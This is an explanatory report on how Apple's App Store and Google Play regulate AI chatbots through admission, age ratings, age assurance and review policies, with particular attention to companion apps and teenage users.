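# App stores as gatekeepers for the safety of AI chatbots

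## What an app store controls, and who else answers for a chatbot

An app store is a service that lets phone users find and install apps. The two largest are Apple's App Store, which serves iPhones and iPads, and Google Play, which serves most phones outside China that run Google's Android operating system. An AI chatbot is a program that answers typed or spoken messages in ordinary language. The best known is ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI.

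Apple and Google decide which chatbots enter their stores, what age label each one carries and when to take one down. They do this under their own contracts with app developers, as they did for games and dating apps long before ChatGPT, and no legislature gave them the job of regulating AI. Lawmakers have recently begun to build on that position, mostly out of concern for children. *Bill Study App Store Accountability Act* (2026), written for Virginia's legislature, cites research by the nonprofit Common Sense Media in which nearly three in four teenagers had used companion chatbots, which are used or designed for a continuing social, emotional or romantic relationship. Around a third of those users had felt uncomfortable with something the chatbot said or did.

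The Virginia study calls the stores an important gatekeeper but says they do not directly cause such harms, which happen after the user has opened the app. Most of the disagreement over what stores should do about chatbots arises because a store can approve an app without knowing what happens when people use it.

### The path of one message

Suppose a fifteen-year-old types a question into a chatbot app on a phone. The operating system, the phone's base software, passes the keystrokes to the app. The app encrypts the message and sends it over the internet to the provider, the company that offers the chatbot to the public and sets its terms of use. The provider's servers typically add instructions that the user never sees, such as what character to play and which subjects to refuse to discuss, and may run the message through a filter. The model, a system trained to generate text, then writes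 a reply, and the app displays it. The app store was involved earlier, when it accepted the app and the teenager installed it, but it has no part in this exchange.

The company that developed the model set its general tendencies in training, including how readily it will discuss self-harm or sex. If a separate provider uses the model through the developer's servers, the developer can see the messages, though usually not who wrote them. It can also end the provider's access. If the provider downloads the model and runs it on its own machines, the developer cannot see the messages, change that copy of the model, or cut off access to it.

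The provider sees the most because it holds the account and the conversation. It can also change the hidden instructions, the filters or the model from one day to the next without releasing a new version of the app, so the chatbot people use in April may differ a good deal from the one a store's reviewers tested in March.

The store sees the app's code package, the developer's description of it, purchases, users' public reviews, and the replies its reviewers get when they test the chatbot. It can refuse or remove the app but cannot edit the chatbot's replies. The operating system can track which apps are open and for how long, and it can block an app or limit its hours. It also stores account details, often including a birth date. The user controls what they type and, in many cases, the birth date on the account.

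Some companies fill several of these roles. OpenAI develops the models behind ChatGPT and also provides the chatbot. Google develops the Gemini models, offers the Gemini chatbot, makes Android and runs the app store that Gemini's rivals must apply to.

Apple approves a chatbot app and takes the payment, but the conversation, which is the interaction that could hurt someone, runs between the phone and the provider. Advocates of store-level age checks sometimes say the store sees much more than this. In *The Case for App Stores to Age Gate Harmful Online Products*, Thayer (2025) writes that Apple "must already approve every interaction between developers and iOS users", which goes too far for a chatbot. Thayer leads the Digital Progress Institute, which helped design the App Store Accountability Act, a model law that would make stores check ages.

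### The store's levers

What the store does have is a set of powers over whether, how and to whom an app is available.

| Lever | What the store decides | Effect on a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Admission | Whether the app and its updates pass review | Without approval, the store does not list it |
| Age rating | Which label, such as 13+ or 18+, the app carries | Parental controls can block it by label |
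| Search and advertising | Where the app ranks and which paid placements it may have | Decides which chatbots a browsing user meets first |
| Payment | The terms for selling subscriptions inside the app, and the store's commission | Sets the provider's income from phone users |
| Parental controls | What a child's account may install or buy without a parent | Can put an adult's decision before the first message |
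| Removal | Whether the app stays listed | Ends new installations; copies already on phones generally go on working |
| Expulsion | Whether the developer keeps its account | Takes down all the company's apps at once |

Admission is the broadest of these powers, since every app on either store must first pass review, as the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) noted in 2026. Ranking deserves more attention than it gets. Sensor Tower (2026), a market research firm, counted more than 200,000 apps that mention AI in their descriptions, and a teenager searching for an AI friend will probably look at only the first few results.

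Some app store controls work only if other people act too. An age rating keeps a child out of an app only if a parent has turned on the controls that enforce it and the account lists the child's true age. The Virginia study cites a representative 2025 survey in which only 47% of parents used parental controls on smartphones, with the lowest use among parents whose children spent the most time on screens.

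Handling payments gives a store both influence and a financial stake. Google Play's average commission in the UK was between 20% and 30% in every year from 2020 to 2024, according to the CMA's *Market outcomes* (2025). A store that removes a popular chatbot loses its share of the subscriptions. Thayer points out that, under 2014 settlements with US regulators, Apple and Google must obtain express, informed consent before they bill for purchases inside apps. A store can get an account holder's consent to a charge without knowing how old anyone is, so this requirement does not support Thayer's inference that both companies must in theory already have age checks.

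Few outside rules govern how the stores use these powers, and those that exist mostly protect developers. Since April 1, 2026, Apple and Google have operated in the UK under commitments to review and rank apps fairly, objectively and transparently. The CMA's *Improving the way Apple and Google deliver app store services* (2026) lists clear explanations for rejected apps and a way to appeal among these commitments. They are voluntary, an approach that most of the 53 respondents to the regulator's consultation disagreed with, and the CMA itself names the lack of direct enforcement as its main drawback. A chatbot provider can use the commitments to contest an unfair rejection, but they offer nothing to a parent who thinks the store should have rejected the chatbot.

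### Why people call the stores gatekeepers

Thayer rightly stresses that what Apple and Google call guidelines are terms of a private contract, which developers must accept to list their apps. A store can enforce these terms by removing an app, without first going to court.

A contract like that matters because developers can't easily go elsewhere. Android accounted for 74% of smartphones sold worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, Apple's iOS for 21%, and Huawei's HarmonyOS for the remaining 5%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights*. The split varies by country, with iPhones making up 54% of sales in the United States and 8% in India. Mobile web traffic is a closer measure of use than sales. Android had 68.5% of that traffic and iOS 31.3% between January and September 2026, according to StatCounter figures relayed by MobiLoud, a software vendor.

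An operating system's share can also differ from its store's share, because Android phones can carry other stores, and in China they mostly do. The best public evidence comes from the UK, where 90 to 100% of mobile devices run on Apple's or Google's platform, according to the CMA (2025), which publishes ranges to protect company data. Google Play accounted for 90 to 100% of app downloads within Google's system in 2024, and *Market outcomes* puts all stores other than Apple's and Google's at no more than 5% of UK downloads. The CMA says that developers of iPhone apps have "no choice" but the App Store in the UK. Some other jurisdictions have required more room for alternative distribution, meaning installation from other marketplaces or from the web.

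In October 2025 the CMA (2025) gave both companies "strategic market status", a legal designation for firms with substantial and entrenched market power. The designation allows the regulator to impose conduct rules, but it is not a finding of wrongdoing. The CMA based it partly on the finding that people rarely switch between Apple and Android, so a chatbot provider expelled from one store cannot expect its users to buy a different phone to follow it.

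Such a provider may have many users and much revenue at stake. Sensor Tower estimates that ChatGPT's app passed one billion monthly users in May 2026, faster than any app before it. The American Bazaar, drawing on the same firm's data, gives 662 million monthly users for Gemini and 245 million for Claude, from the American company Anthropic. ChatGPT was the world's most downloaded app in the second quarter of 2026, 9to5Mac reported. In the third quarter it overtook TikTok as the app with the highest revenue, according to a Taipei news report, *AI應用顛覆App市場生態 ChatGPT躍全球營收冠軍、手遊面臨挑戰* (吳, 2026).

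Much of the money passes through the stores. Appfigures' *ChatGPT at 3* estimates that in April 2026 users spent $301 million on ChatGPT through the App Store and Google Play, and a combined $138 million on Gemini, Claude, Grok, Microsoft Copilot and Perplexity.

Sensor Tower's *Q4 Digital Market Index* reports that, at the end of 2025, 64% of people who used generative AI tools reached them only through mobile apps. This is the most telling number for the gatekeeper argument, because a chatbot missing from the store is practically unavailable to those people unless they think to use a browser.

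Most users reach chatbots through the app stores, but people apparently spend more time on chatbot websites than in the apps. Sensor Tower projected 36 billion hours in generative AI apps for the first half of 2026, or about 18 billion a quarter, while people spent about 23 billion hours on generative AI websites in the first quarter alone. The heaviest users may well be adults working on computers, in which case the stores would control a larger share of teenagers' use than of use overall, but none of these figures separates users by age.

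App stores also have less power over large providers than small ones. ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek accounted for nearly 90% of the time people spent in AI assistant apps in early 2026. Companies that large have well-known websites to fall back on if a store removes their apps. A small companion app that people find by searching the store may have no other way to reach users, so removal would probably end its owner's business.

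### Ratings, terms and the user's real age

A chatbot can have both an age rating and a minimum age, but neither establishes how old a user is. The age rating is the label that the store shows for the app, based on content descriptors, which are the features and kinds of content that the developer declares. The minimum age is part of the terms, the contract between provider and user, and is the youngest age at which the provider allows a person to use the service. Age assurance is any method of establishing a user's age or age range.

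An app's age rating, the minimum age in its terms and its age checks may not match. For example, a companion chatbot might be rated 13+ and set a minimum age of 18 in its terms, but have no age check. The phone's settings would let a fifteen-year-old whose parents allow 13+ apps install it. The teenager would break the provider's terms by sending the first message, but the app store and the provider might never find out.

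Methods of age assurance differ mainly in what stands behind the answer:

- **Declaration:** the user, or someone acting for the user, states an age and nobody checks it against a document (US laws often say "attestation").
- **Estimation:** software judges a likely age from physical or behavioral traits, most commonly from an image of the face.
- **Inference:** a company draws an indirect conclusion from some other verified fact, such as ownership of a financial product that only adults can hold.
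- **Verification:** a company works out the age from a date of birth that an official source, such as a passport, confirms.

The *Bill Study App Store Accountability Act* explains that the international standard on age assurance, ISO/IEC 27566-1, recognizes estimation, inference and verification as its core methods and treats an unchecked declaration of age as a weak control. But verification excludes people without documents, and estimation is least accurate near legal age thresholds, where accuracy matters most for applying the law.

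Who should have to do the checking is now the main legal question. A store-level duty falls on the app store or operating system, for example to establish a user's age when the account is opened or to get a parent's consent before a download. A provider-level duty falls on the company that runs the chatbot, for example to keep sexual role-play away from minors or to respond properly when a user mentions suicide. (Many sources call this a platform-level duty, a confusing name, since Apple and Google run platforms too.)

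An app store can check a user's age once on behalf of every app, which spares users from showing a passport to dozens of companies, but it will not know when a conversation has turned dangerous. The chatbot provider can know that, but may not know that the user is fifteen. To address this, the store or operating system can send the app an age signal, which gives the user's age range, and the provider has to act on it. American states disagree about how much proof of age the signal should require. *App Stores, Device Makers Thrust Into Age Verification Battle* (Jones, 2025) contrasts Utah and Texas, whose laws call for verified ages and parental consent, with California, which accepts an age that the user types in.

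## Giving an AI chatbot an age rating

Apple and Google each calculate an app's age rating from a form that the developer fills in, without any record of what the app has shown people. This works well enough for a game, whose makers know every scene before release, but a chatbot's provider has to predict what the model will write to users.

### Apple's questionnaire

Developers answer Apple's questions in App Store Connect, the website where they submit and manage their apps. Apple's *Set an app age rating* gives the procedure:

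1. The developer ticks the in-app controls that the app has, such as parental controls or age assurance, and its capabilities, such as web browsing or messaging between users.
2. For each kind of sensitive content, the developer states whether it appears infrequently, frequently or not at all. A few questions, such as the one on gambling, need only a yes or no.
3. Apple calculates a global rating and any regional ones.
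4. The developer accepts the result or picks a higher rating. The form has no option for a lower one.

If the provider's own terms set a minimum age above the calculated rating, the developer must raise the rating to match.

Apple's current age ratings date from July 2025, when it added 13+, 16+ and 18+ to the existing 4+ and 9+ and dropped 12+ and 17+, according to MacRumors' *Apple Overhauls App Store Age Ratings*. Apple assigned new ratings to all existing apps based on developers' earlier answers, then gave developers until January 31, 2026 to answer additional questions, including some about in-app controls, capabilities and medical content. Developers who missed the deadline could not submit updates until they had answered.

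Apple's *Age ratings values and definitions* matches each answer to a label. These are the entries that matter most for a chatbot:

| Rating | Answers that lead to it |
|---|---|
| 4+ | Parental controls; age assurance; messaging between users; advertising |
| 9+ | Health or wellness topics; infrequent profanity; infrequent mature or suggestive themes |
| 13+ | Infrequent sexual content or nudity; infrequent medical information; infrequent references to alcohol, tobacco or drugs |
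| 16+ | Frequent mature or suggestive themes; frequent medical information; unrestricted web access |
| 18+ | Frequent sexual content or nudity; frequent references to alcohol, tobacco or drugs; Dating and Relationships |
| Unrated | Any graphic sexual content, which keeps the app out of the App Store |

The app's rating is in effect the strictest label that any single answer triggers. Ten mild answers do not add up to a stricter label, and nothing offsets a serious answer.

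In-app controls are at the top of the form, but they have little effect on the rating. Apple puts parental controls and age assurance in the 4+ row and lists no lower rating for apps that have them, so a chatbot that checks ages carefully gets the same rating as an otherwise identical one that doesn't check at all. Apple does show parents on the app's store page that the controls exist. A filter can lower the rating only indirectly, by making some kind of content rare enough to change the answer about how often it appears.

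None of Apple's categories covers conversation with an AI as such. The "Messaging and Chat" capability refers to users communicating with one another, so a chatbot's replies affect its rating only through the kinds of content they contain. Apple's *Age Ratings*, a technical reference for developers, shows that the options for describing this content have changed from "infrequent or mild" and "frequent or intense" to "infrequent" and "frequent". If a chatbot flirts gently in every conversation, its developer would once have had to judge which option fit, since the suggestive content is both mild and frequent. Under the new wording, it is plainly frequent.

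The same answers can produce different labels in different countries. Frequent mature or suggestive themes lead to a rating of 16+ in most of the world, A18 in Brazil and 12+ in South Korea. Vietnam also has its own scale. Australia's exceptions cover only loot boxes and simulated gambling. Brazil's Ministry of Justice and Public Security and South Korea's games rating committee can also issue an official rating that replaces Apple's calculated one in their country.

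### Rating what an app might generate

In 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared, Apple refused to approve an update to BlueMail, an email app rated 4+, unless its developer, Blix, raised the rating to 17+ or added content filtering. The update used OpenAI's technology to draft emails from the user's earlier messages and calendar events. Apple's reviewers worried that the tool could generate content unsuitable for children, according to MacRumors' *Apple Seemingly Restricting Generative AI Apps to 17+ or Older App Store*, which relays reporting by the Wall Street Journal.

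Blix objected that BlueMail already filtered content, that a much higher rating could deter new users, and that other apps advertising similar features had no such restriction. Apple replied that developers could appeal and that it was looking into the complaint. Microsoft's Bing, which had recently added ChatGPT's technology, was rated 17+ on the App Store but not on Google Play, which suggests that Apple was demanding the rating from other developers as well as Blix.

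The 17+ rating normally went to apps that contained offensive language, sexual content or references to drugs, but the reviewers were judging the software by what it could write. A tool for answering work emails may be able to write something obscene but almost never do so.

In 2025 Apple began covering chatbots in its age-rating questionnaire. Its email to developers about the new ratings, which 9to5Mac quoted, told them to consider all app features, "including AI assistants and chatbot functionality", when judging how often sensitive content appears. This test is more lenient for an app like BlueMail, because a developer can truthfully report that sexual content is infrequent and get a 13+ rating.

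Apple's distinction between infrequent and frequent content is hard to apply to a general chatbot, because its published definitions give no threshold between the two. If one conversation in a thousand turned sexual, that would be a small share of the total, but a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users would still have a very large number of them. Frequency also depends on what users ask for, and it may change when the provider changes the model. The provider could estimate it by classifying a sample of conversations, but Apple has no such sample to check the provider's answer against.

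Some of the definitions are also broad enough to cover ordinary use. Mature or Suggestive Themes includes war, political strife, real-world crimes and moral dilemmas as well as sexual innuendo. The developer of a chatbot that helps teenagers with history homework could truthfully answer "frequent" and receive a 16+ rating.

### The descriptor for romantic companions

In November 2026 Apple added a question that does not depend on how often the content appears. Apple's developer news page *Siri AI is now open to all developers* announced two new content descriptors, "Shared Location" and "Dating and Relationships". Dating and Relationships covers features that enable dating or relationship connections between real people, as well as "a virtual companion that engages a user in sexual or romantic content". An app with either of these features is rated at least 18+.

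The questions became available on November 16, 2026. Developers must answer them when they next submit an update or edit the questionnaire, and must have answered them for every app by January 12, 2027. Until then, a companion chatbot can keep its old label if its provider doesn't submit an update or edit the questionnaire. Apple did not mention in its notice any penalty for missing the deadline.

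Apple gives the example of a persistent character, avatar or conversational companion that has sexual or romantic exchanges with the user, "whether scripted or generated". Under that wording, a provider cannot argue that romantic lines it did not write are not part of its app.

The descriptor leads to a rating of A18 in Brazil and 19+ in South Korea. A developer who believes an app should have a lower rating in Brazil can ask the ministry for an official one. Apple's example is an app that lets parents and children share their location, not a companion app.

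Most large dating services already limit themselves to adults, according to TechCrunch coverage cited by Rechsteiner (2026) in *App Store*. The change therefore probably matters more for AI companions than for dating. Сизов (2026), in *Apple обмежує доступ до ШІ додатків для знайомств*, raises the harder case of apps in which companionship is one feature among many. Apple's question has no "infrequent" option, and its definition makes no exception for a feature that is optional, switched off by default or open only to adults. One romantic character would therefore seem to be enough to give a large general-purpose app an adult rating.

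The definition is less clear about a chatbot that has no romantic character but will play one if asked. Apple's examples describe a persistent companion, so a single evening of role-play does not obviously fit, but a chatbot that remembers the relationship and resumes it the next day comes much closer. Providers will have to judge whether their chatbot meets the definition, and Apple's reviewers may disagree with them.

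### One chatbot, before and after

Consider an invented general chatbot that answers questions, helps with schoolwork and offers one optional extra, a romantic persona that flirts and describes mild intimacy but nothing explicit. Few users turn it on. The provider might answer Apple's questions like this:

| Question | Answer | Rating it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Parental controls | Yes | 4+ |
| Health or wellness topics | Yes | 9+ |
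| Mature or suggestive themes | Infrequent | 9+ |
| Medical or treatment information | Infrequent | 13+ |
| Alcohol, tobacco or drug references | Infrequent | 13+ |
| Sexual content or nudity | Infrequent | 13+ |
| Unrestricted web access | No | None |
| Dating and Relationships (new) | Yes | 18+ |

Adding the last row raises the chatbot's rating from 13+ to 18+, even though the chatbot and the provider's earlier answers are unchanged. The regional labels also rise, from A14 to A18 in Brazil, from 12+ to 19+ in South Korea and from 12+ to 18+ in Vietnam.

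Before November, the rating depended on how the provider answered the question about sexual content, which Apple defines to include mild romantic intimacy and sensual dialogue. "Infrequent" gave 13+ and "frequent" gave 18+, so if the persona became popular, the correct rating would rise from 13+ to 18+ without any new feature. A provider that wanted to keep teenage users therefore had a reason to answer "infrequent". The new question is whether the provider offers a romantic companion, which leaves no room for that judgment.

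If the provider had answered "frequent" on medical information, or let users browse the whole web inside the app, the earlier rating would have been 16+ and the new one would still be 18+. To return to 13+, the provider would have to remove the persona from the app, perhaps moving it to a separate app rated 18+. Checking users' ages before turning on the persona might protect teenagers just as well, but it would not change the rating under Apple's table.

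### Google Play and the International Age Rating Coalition

Google leaves the ratings to outside bodies. The International Age Rating Coalition (IARC) is an alliance of rating authorities, most of which began with video games. Its members include the ESRB in North America, PEGI in much of Europe and USK in Germany. A developer answers one questionnaire, and each authority's rules turn the answers into a label for its territory.

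Google's *Content rating requirements for apps, games, and the ads served on both* describes how a developer gets an app rated. The developer opens the questionnaire in Play Console, Google's counterpart to App Store Connect, enters an email address, chooses a category for the app and answers the questions. A summary page shows the calculated ratings, and the developer either submits them or starts again. Rating authorities may later review an app and change its rating, and the developer can appeal to the authority through a link in the certificate email. If an authority refuses to classify an app, Google removes it in that authority's territory.

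Google requires developers to complete a new questionnaire whenever a change to the app would alter the answers. It warns that it may remove or suspend an app whose content is misrepresented. Developers separately declare their target age groups, and an app whose audience includes children must follow additional rules, including some on advertising.

Google's guide explains the rating scales but does not list the questions, so readers cannot trace the invented chatbot's answers to a label as they can with Apple's table. The scales suggest that the label would vary between rating bodies. The ESRB's Teen rating, for ages 13 and up, allows suggestive themes, while USK's description of its 16 label includes apps with an erotic or sexual focus. PEGI also has a "Parental guidance recommended" label for apps without predefined content, such as streaming services where the user chooses from a wide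 range. A general chatbot fits that description fairly well, but the label gives parents little idea of which conversations to expect.

Rating systems can assign very different ages to the same app. On April 15, 2026, the IARC tool classified the game *AI Girlfriend: Virtual Exp* as Mature Accompanied in Australia for strong sexual references and sexualized imagery, according to Australian Classification's *Latest classification decisions*. That category legally bars people under 15 from the game unless a parent or adult guardian accompanies them. Under Apple's new descriptor, the game would be rated 18+ if its virtual girlfriend engages the player in sexual or romantic content.

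Google's closest equivalent to that descriptor is a policy on who may use an app. Under Google's *Age-Restricted Content and Functionality*, apps whose core purpose is dating or matchmaking must use Play Console's tools to block minors. If dating is only incidental, the app can stay open to minors as long as an age gate keeps them out of that feature. Google extended the policy to anonymous and random chat apps on August 26, 2026, but the policy does not mention AI companions. An exception like the one for incidental dating features would suit the invented chatbot, whose provider could put the persona behind an age gate and leave schoolwork help open to teenagers, though their protection would then depend on how well the age gate worked.

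The IARC questionnaire is also changing. In June 2026, PEGI began to consider unrestricted communication and features that pressure players to return, such as daily quests, login streaks and losing status after an absence. It applied the criteria immediately to games submitted to it directly and is phasing them into version 11 of the IARC questionnaire (PEGI, 2026). The criteria are for games, but similar questions for other apps would cover companion chatbots that reward daily visits, a feature that questions about sexual or violent content miss.

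### What the label does on a child's phone

Apple's *Design safe and age‑appropriate experiences for your apps and games* describes the rating as the "recommended minimum age to download" an app. Parents can limit downloads by rating. They can also turn on Ask to Buy, which sends them each download request for approval, as described in Apple's *Helping Protect Kids Online* (2025). If they do neither, a child in most places can install a chatbot with any rating.

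In some countries, an 18+ rating now restricts access much more than lower ratings do. Since February 24, 2026, Apple has blocked downloads of 18+ apps in Australia, Brazil and Singapore unless it can confirm that the user is an adult, according to Help Net Security's *Apple blocks 18+ app downloads in select markets*. In those three countries, the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, Google blocks users it has determined to be minors from getting mature content, such as apps rated 18+. It also hides these apps from their search results, although they can still reach an app's page through a direct link.

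The new descriptor raises the invented chatbot's rating to 18+. A fifteen-year-old in Sydney whose parents had set no limits could have downloaded it to an iPhone at a rating of 13+ or 16+, but at 18+ cannot do so unless Apple mistakes the teenager for an adult. The teenager therefore loses access to both the chatbot's schoolwork help and its romance.

Even an accurate and well-enforced rating leaves out many risks. Apple's categories do not cover emotional dependence, flattery or poor responses to users who mention suicide. A companion chatbot that acts as a devoted best friend, avoids romance and offers some self-care advice could be rated 9+. The Dating and Relationships category would not apply to it, though a lonely child might become as attached to it as to a virtual boyfriend. Google tells users that content ratings describe how mature an app's content is, not whether the app is designed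 for a particular age.

A rating is also the same for everyone in a given country, while a chatbot can treat children differently from adults if the provider knows whether the user is a child. Some providers may learn this from an age signal, but the label on the store page does not show whether they act on it.

### How accurate developers' answers are

Both stores rely on self-declaration largely because there are so many apps. Better Internet for Kids (2026), a European online safety initiative, notes that authorities once issued about 1,500 game licenses a year and now issue that many a day. At that volume, a false answer can easily go unnoticed.

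In 2019 the magazine Wired found dozens of games on Google Play with all-ages ratings despite violence, gore or gambling. GamesIndustry.biz's *Google Play hosting inappropriate games with kid-friendly ratings* quotes an acknowledgment that the authorities cannot monitor every app. SuperParent's *Google Play Store Wrestles With Violent, Disturbing Games Rated as Kid-Friendly* (2019) reports IARC's reply that they do "targeted and random testing" and that the vast majority of apps with active users have accurate ratings. Both accounts could be true, since Wired looked for bad examples and did not measure how common they were.

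A more recent study estimates how often apps in Apple's store show content that their developers haven't declared. In *QwenSafe*, Denipitiyage, Seneviratne and Seneviratne (2026) trained an AI model to decide which of Apple's content descriptors apply to an app, based on its screenshots and store description. They took training examples from 2,340 popular apps, treating the developers' declarations as correct, then ran the model on 981 others, chosen from the next most popular in each category and rating. It flagged 9.37% of them, or about 92 apps, as showing at least one kind of undeclared content. Twenty-one of the flagged apps were rated 4+ and 14 were rated 9+.

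The true rate could be higher or lower than 9.37%. On average the model detected only 51% of the descriptors that developers had declared, so it probably missed undeclared ones too. It also raised false alarms. When the researchers asked it to grade content as mild or strong, only about 27% of its "strong" ratings matched the developers' declarations. The apps were collected in 2023, before Apple introduced its current labels, and the sample left out obscure apps, where the researchers would expect more errors.

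Other research points more to inconsistent ratings than to false ones. Denipitiyage and colleagues cite an analysis of Google Play that found a 19.25% rate of inconsistency between different authorities' content ratings, some of which may be legitimate because standards differ by country. They also cite a 2022 investigation by the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which found that Google Play often gave apps a lower rating than Apple did. YouTube and Kik, for example, were rated Teen on Google Play and 17+ on the App Store. Their own comparison found *The Sims FreePlay* rated R18+ on Google Play in Australia and 15+ on the App Store. At least one rating in each such pair must be a poor guide for parents, whichever developer or store is at fault.

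Users notice the problem, although their complaints cannot show how common it is. *Age Matters* (Nirmani, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1,429 reviews that discussed age, drawn from reviews of 70 popular Android apps. Reviewers often complained about content unsuitable for children, and also about age checks that were too strict or made mistakes.

None of this evidence comes from conversations with AI chatbots. Wired and the Canadian investigators did their work before ChatGPT's release, and QwenSafe gives no separate result for chatbots. QwenSafe's method would also work poorly for chatbots, because a companion app can show an innocent greeting in its screenshots and still turn sexual in the tenth message. To test a chatbot properly, researchers would need to hold many long conversations with it, score its replies against Apple's or IARC's definitions, and repeat the work whenever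 the provider changed the model.

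## Getting a chatbot through review and keeping it in the store

A chatbot needs an age rating to get into Apple's or Google's app store, and reviewers also check it against rules on content, privacy and honest conduct. Either company can remove it later for breaking these rules. Google has a policy written for AI-generated content, but Apple does not, so providers must piece together their obligations from Apple's *App Review Guidelines*, many of which are older than ChatGPT.

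### Apple's rules for chatbots

Apple revised the guidelines in November 2025, June 2026 and October 2026. These are the rules that matter most for a chatbot:

| Rule | What it requires | Latest relevant change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | No content that is "offensive, insensitive, upsetting" or "just plain creepy", and no overtly sexual material | Long-standing |
| 1.2 | Filter objectionable material, let users report it, block abusive users, publish contact details | October 2026 |
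| 1.2.1(a) | Identify creators' content that exceeds the app's age rating and restrict it by "verified or declared age" | November 2025 |
| 4.7 and 4.7.5 | Take responsibility for chatbots offered inside the app but outside the submitted program, with the same age restriction | November 2025 |
| 5.1.2(i) | Disclose where personal data goes, including to third-party AI, and get permission first | November 2025 |
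| 2.5.19 | No hidden, dormant or undocumented features, and no misrepresenting the app in review and changing it afterwards | October 2026 |

Apple's list of the October changes includes 1.2 and 2.5.19 but none of the other rules in the table.

Rule 1.1 bans overtly sexual material at any age rating. Apple's definition includes "explicit descriptions" of sexual activity, so the ban also covers chatbots that only write text. The rule is otherwise loose, and Apple tells developers they will know the line when they cross it. Tsai (2026), in *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts*, quotes Phillip Shoemaker, a former head of Apple's App Review department. Shoemaker wrote the guidelines and deliberately kept them vague so that reviewers could judge new kinds of apps and bad actors could not argue their way around the text. A game developer who misjudges the line can cut the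 offending scene, but a chatbot's replies are not fixed in advance, so its provider can only make offending ones less likely.

Rule 1.2, on user-generated content, suits services where people write characters for others to talk to, since those characters are much like posts on a social network. It suits one-to-one chatbots less well, because the provider's own model writes the text that might offend. Apple extended the rule in October 2026, after reports about apps that make fake nude images of real people. Apps must now "proactively prevent" nonconsensual intimate imagery, including AI-made images, as well as remove it. The new text also covers apps for creating content with AI, according to ConductAtlas' *Apple App Store Review Guidelines*, a machine-written summary from a service that tracks changes to companies' terms.

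A chatbot that makes pictures clearly belongs in that group. One that only writes text might also belong, and a cautious provider would build all four safeguards anyway. A provider could use the blocking of abusive users to shut out people who keep trying to get forbidden images, even though they are talking to a machine.

A provider that breaks the content rules may keep its listing for a time. Since June 2026, Apple can remove an app if its developer has no plan for fixing content violations, and keep it out until the developer can show improvement, according to MacRumors' *Apple Updates App Store Guidelines With Stricter Rules for Low-Quality Apps* (2026). For egregious or repeated violations, Apple can remove the app immediately and expel the developer from its developer program. The June revision also made developers responsible for age-appropriate experiences, ConductAtlas reports.

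Apple can remove an app without notice if it has user-generated content and people "end up" using it mainly for pornography, bullying or threats. Apple has since added random and anonymous chat to that list, as 9to5Mac's *Apple says 'random or anonymous chat' apps no longer welcome* describes. Because the rule depends on how people use the app, a provider could lose its place in the store even if it designed the app for something else.

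### Age limits and data inside the app

Apple's rules 1.2.1(a) and 4.7.5 let an app carry some material above its own age rating if it restricts younger users' access. Rule 1.2.1(a) concerns creators, meaning members of a user community who make content inside the app. Rule 4.7 covers software, including chatbots, that an app offers but that is not in its binary, the compiled program that the developer submits. This software must follow the store's rules, and the host app needs Apple's permission to give it access to the phone's built-in functions, according to Open Terms Archive's *Apple updates App Store rules on data use, age-gating, external software*. PPC Land's *Apple tightens App Store age controls and data sharing disclosure* reports that the November 2025 revision added 1.2.1(a) and named small web-based apps and games in 4.7.

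Suppose a 13+ app hosts thousands of chatbots written by its users, and one of them plays a drug dealer who talks about little but drugs. The app can apparently keep its rating if it labels that character and asks users for a birth date before they can open it. Apple accepts a declared age, so a fifteen-year-old can open the character by entering a false birth year. If a character plays the user's boyfriend, however, Apple's new question about virtual companions would apparently raise the whole app's rating to 18+, even with the age gate.

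Rule 5.1.2(i) matters most to small providers. A companion app that sends each message to another company's model shares personal data with third-party AI, so it needs the user's explicit permission before the first exchange. OpenAI runs its own models, so ChatGPT's app does not need that permission just to produce a reply. However, people can reveal just as much about an illness or a marriage to a company that runs its own model.

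Other rules partly cover that case. An app that lets users create an account must also let them delete the account from inside the app. Advertisements in an app may not target people based on sensitive data such as health information. This restriction matters more as chatbots carry advertising.

### Google Play's policy on AI-generated content

Google's *AI-Generated Content* policy applies to chatbots when interacting with the chatbot is "a central feature of the app", and to apps that generate images or video from a prompt. Developers must prevent their apps from generating anything that Google Play's other policies restrict, such as content that facilitates child abuse. They must also let users report offensive content without leaving the app.

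Those reports go to the developer, who "should" use them to improve filtering and moderation. A responsible developer will learn a good deal from them. But the policy does not require developers to forward the reports to Google, so a developer could ignore them without Google finding out.

Google's explanation of the policy lists three exemptions:

- apps that host AI-generated content but cannot create it
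- apps that do nothing except summarize material that AI did not generate, such as a book
- productivity tools, such as email apps, in which AI enhances a function they already had

BlueMail, the email app whose AI drafting tool Apple's reviewers objected to in 2023, would be exempt if that tool were its only use of AI. Exempt apps must still follow Google's other rules.

The same explanation lists examples of violations, including sexual deepfakes, recordings of real people that facilitate scams, deceptive election content, malicious code, and content that encourages self-harm or dangerous activities. Google also bans generative AI apps "primarily intended to be sexually gratifying", and makes no exception for apps limited to adults.

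The word "primarily" leaves room for argument. An app sold as a sexual chat partner clearly breaks the rule. A general chatbot that sometimes writes an erotic scene does not, though it may break Google's separate restrictions on sexual content, which cover depictions of sex acts and lewd material. The difficult case is a companion app that advertises affection and lets the user steer the conversation toward sex. Its owner can say that the app is for company, even if most of its paying users may want sexual conversation.

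Aquino (2026), who oversees trust and safety for Google Play, Android and the Chrome browser, warns in *Ensuring Safety in the Generative AI Ecosystem* that Google acts against apps advertised on any platform as sexually explicit or able to undress people in photographs, even when those claims are false. Developers are also responsible for advertisements that an authorized third party created for them.

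### Whether Google's age restrictions reach AI companions

Google's Age-Restricted Content and Functionality policy would be the obvious place for a rule on AI companions. Google's *Policy announcement* (2025) applied the policy to any app with matchmaking or dating features, but under the current wording, the full duty to block minors covers such apps only if their core function is "to facilitate matchmaking or dating".

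The word "facilitate" suggests an app that helps two people meet, which an AI girlfriend does not do. Most developers will probably read it that way, though Google could decide that talking to an AI girlfriend is a form of dating.

On the same day in August 2026, according to Google's policy timeline, Google barred developers of anonymous chat apps from targeting children and extended its Child Safety Standards to anonymous and random chat apps. That extension does not settle the matter either, because all three changes seem intended to protect users from strangers. A teenager talking to a romantic chatbot on Google Play therefore depends mainly on the app's content rating and the controls attached to it.

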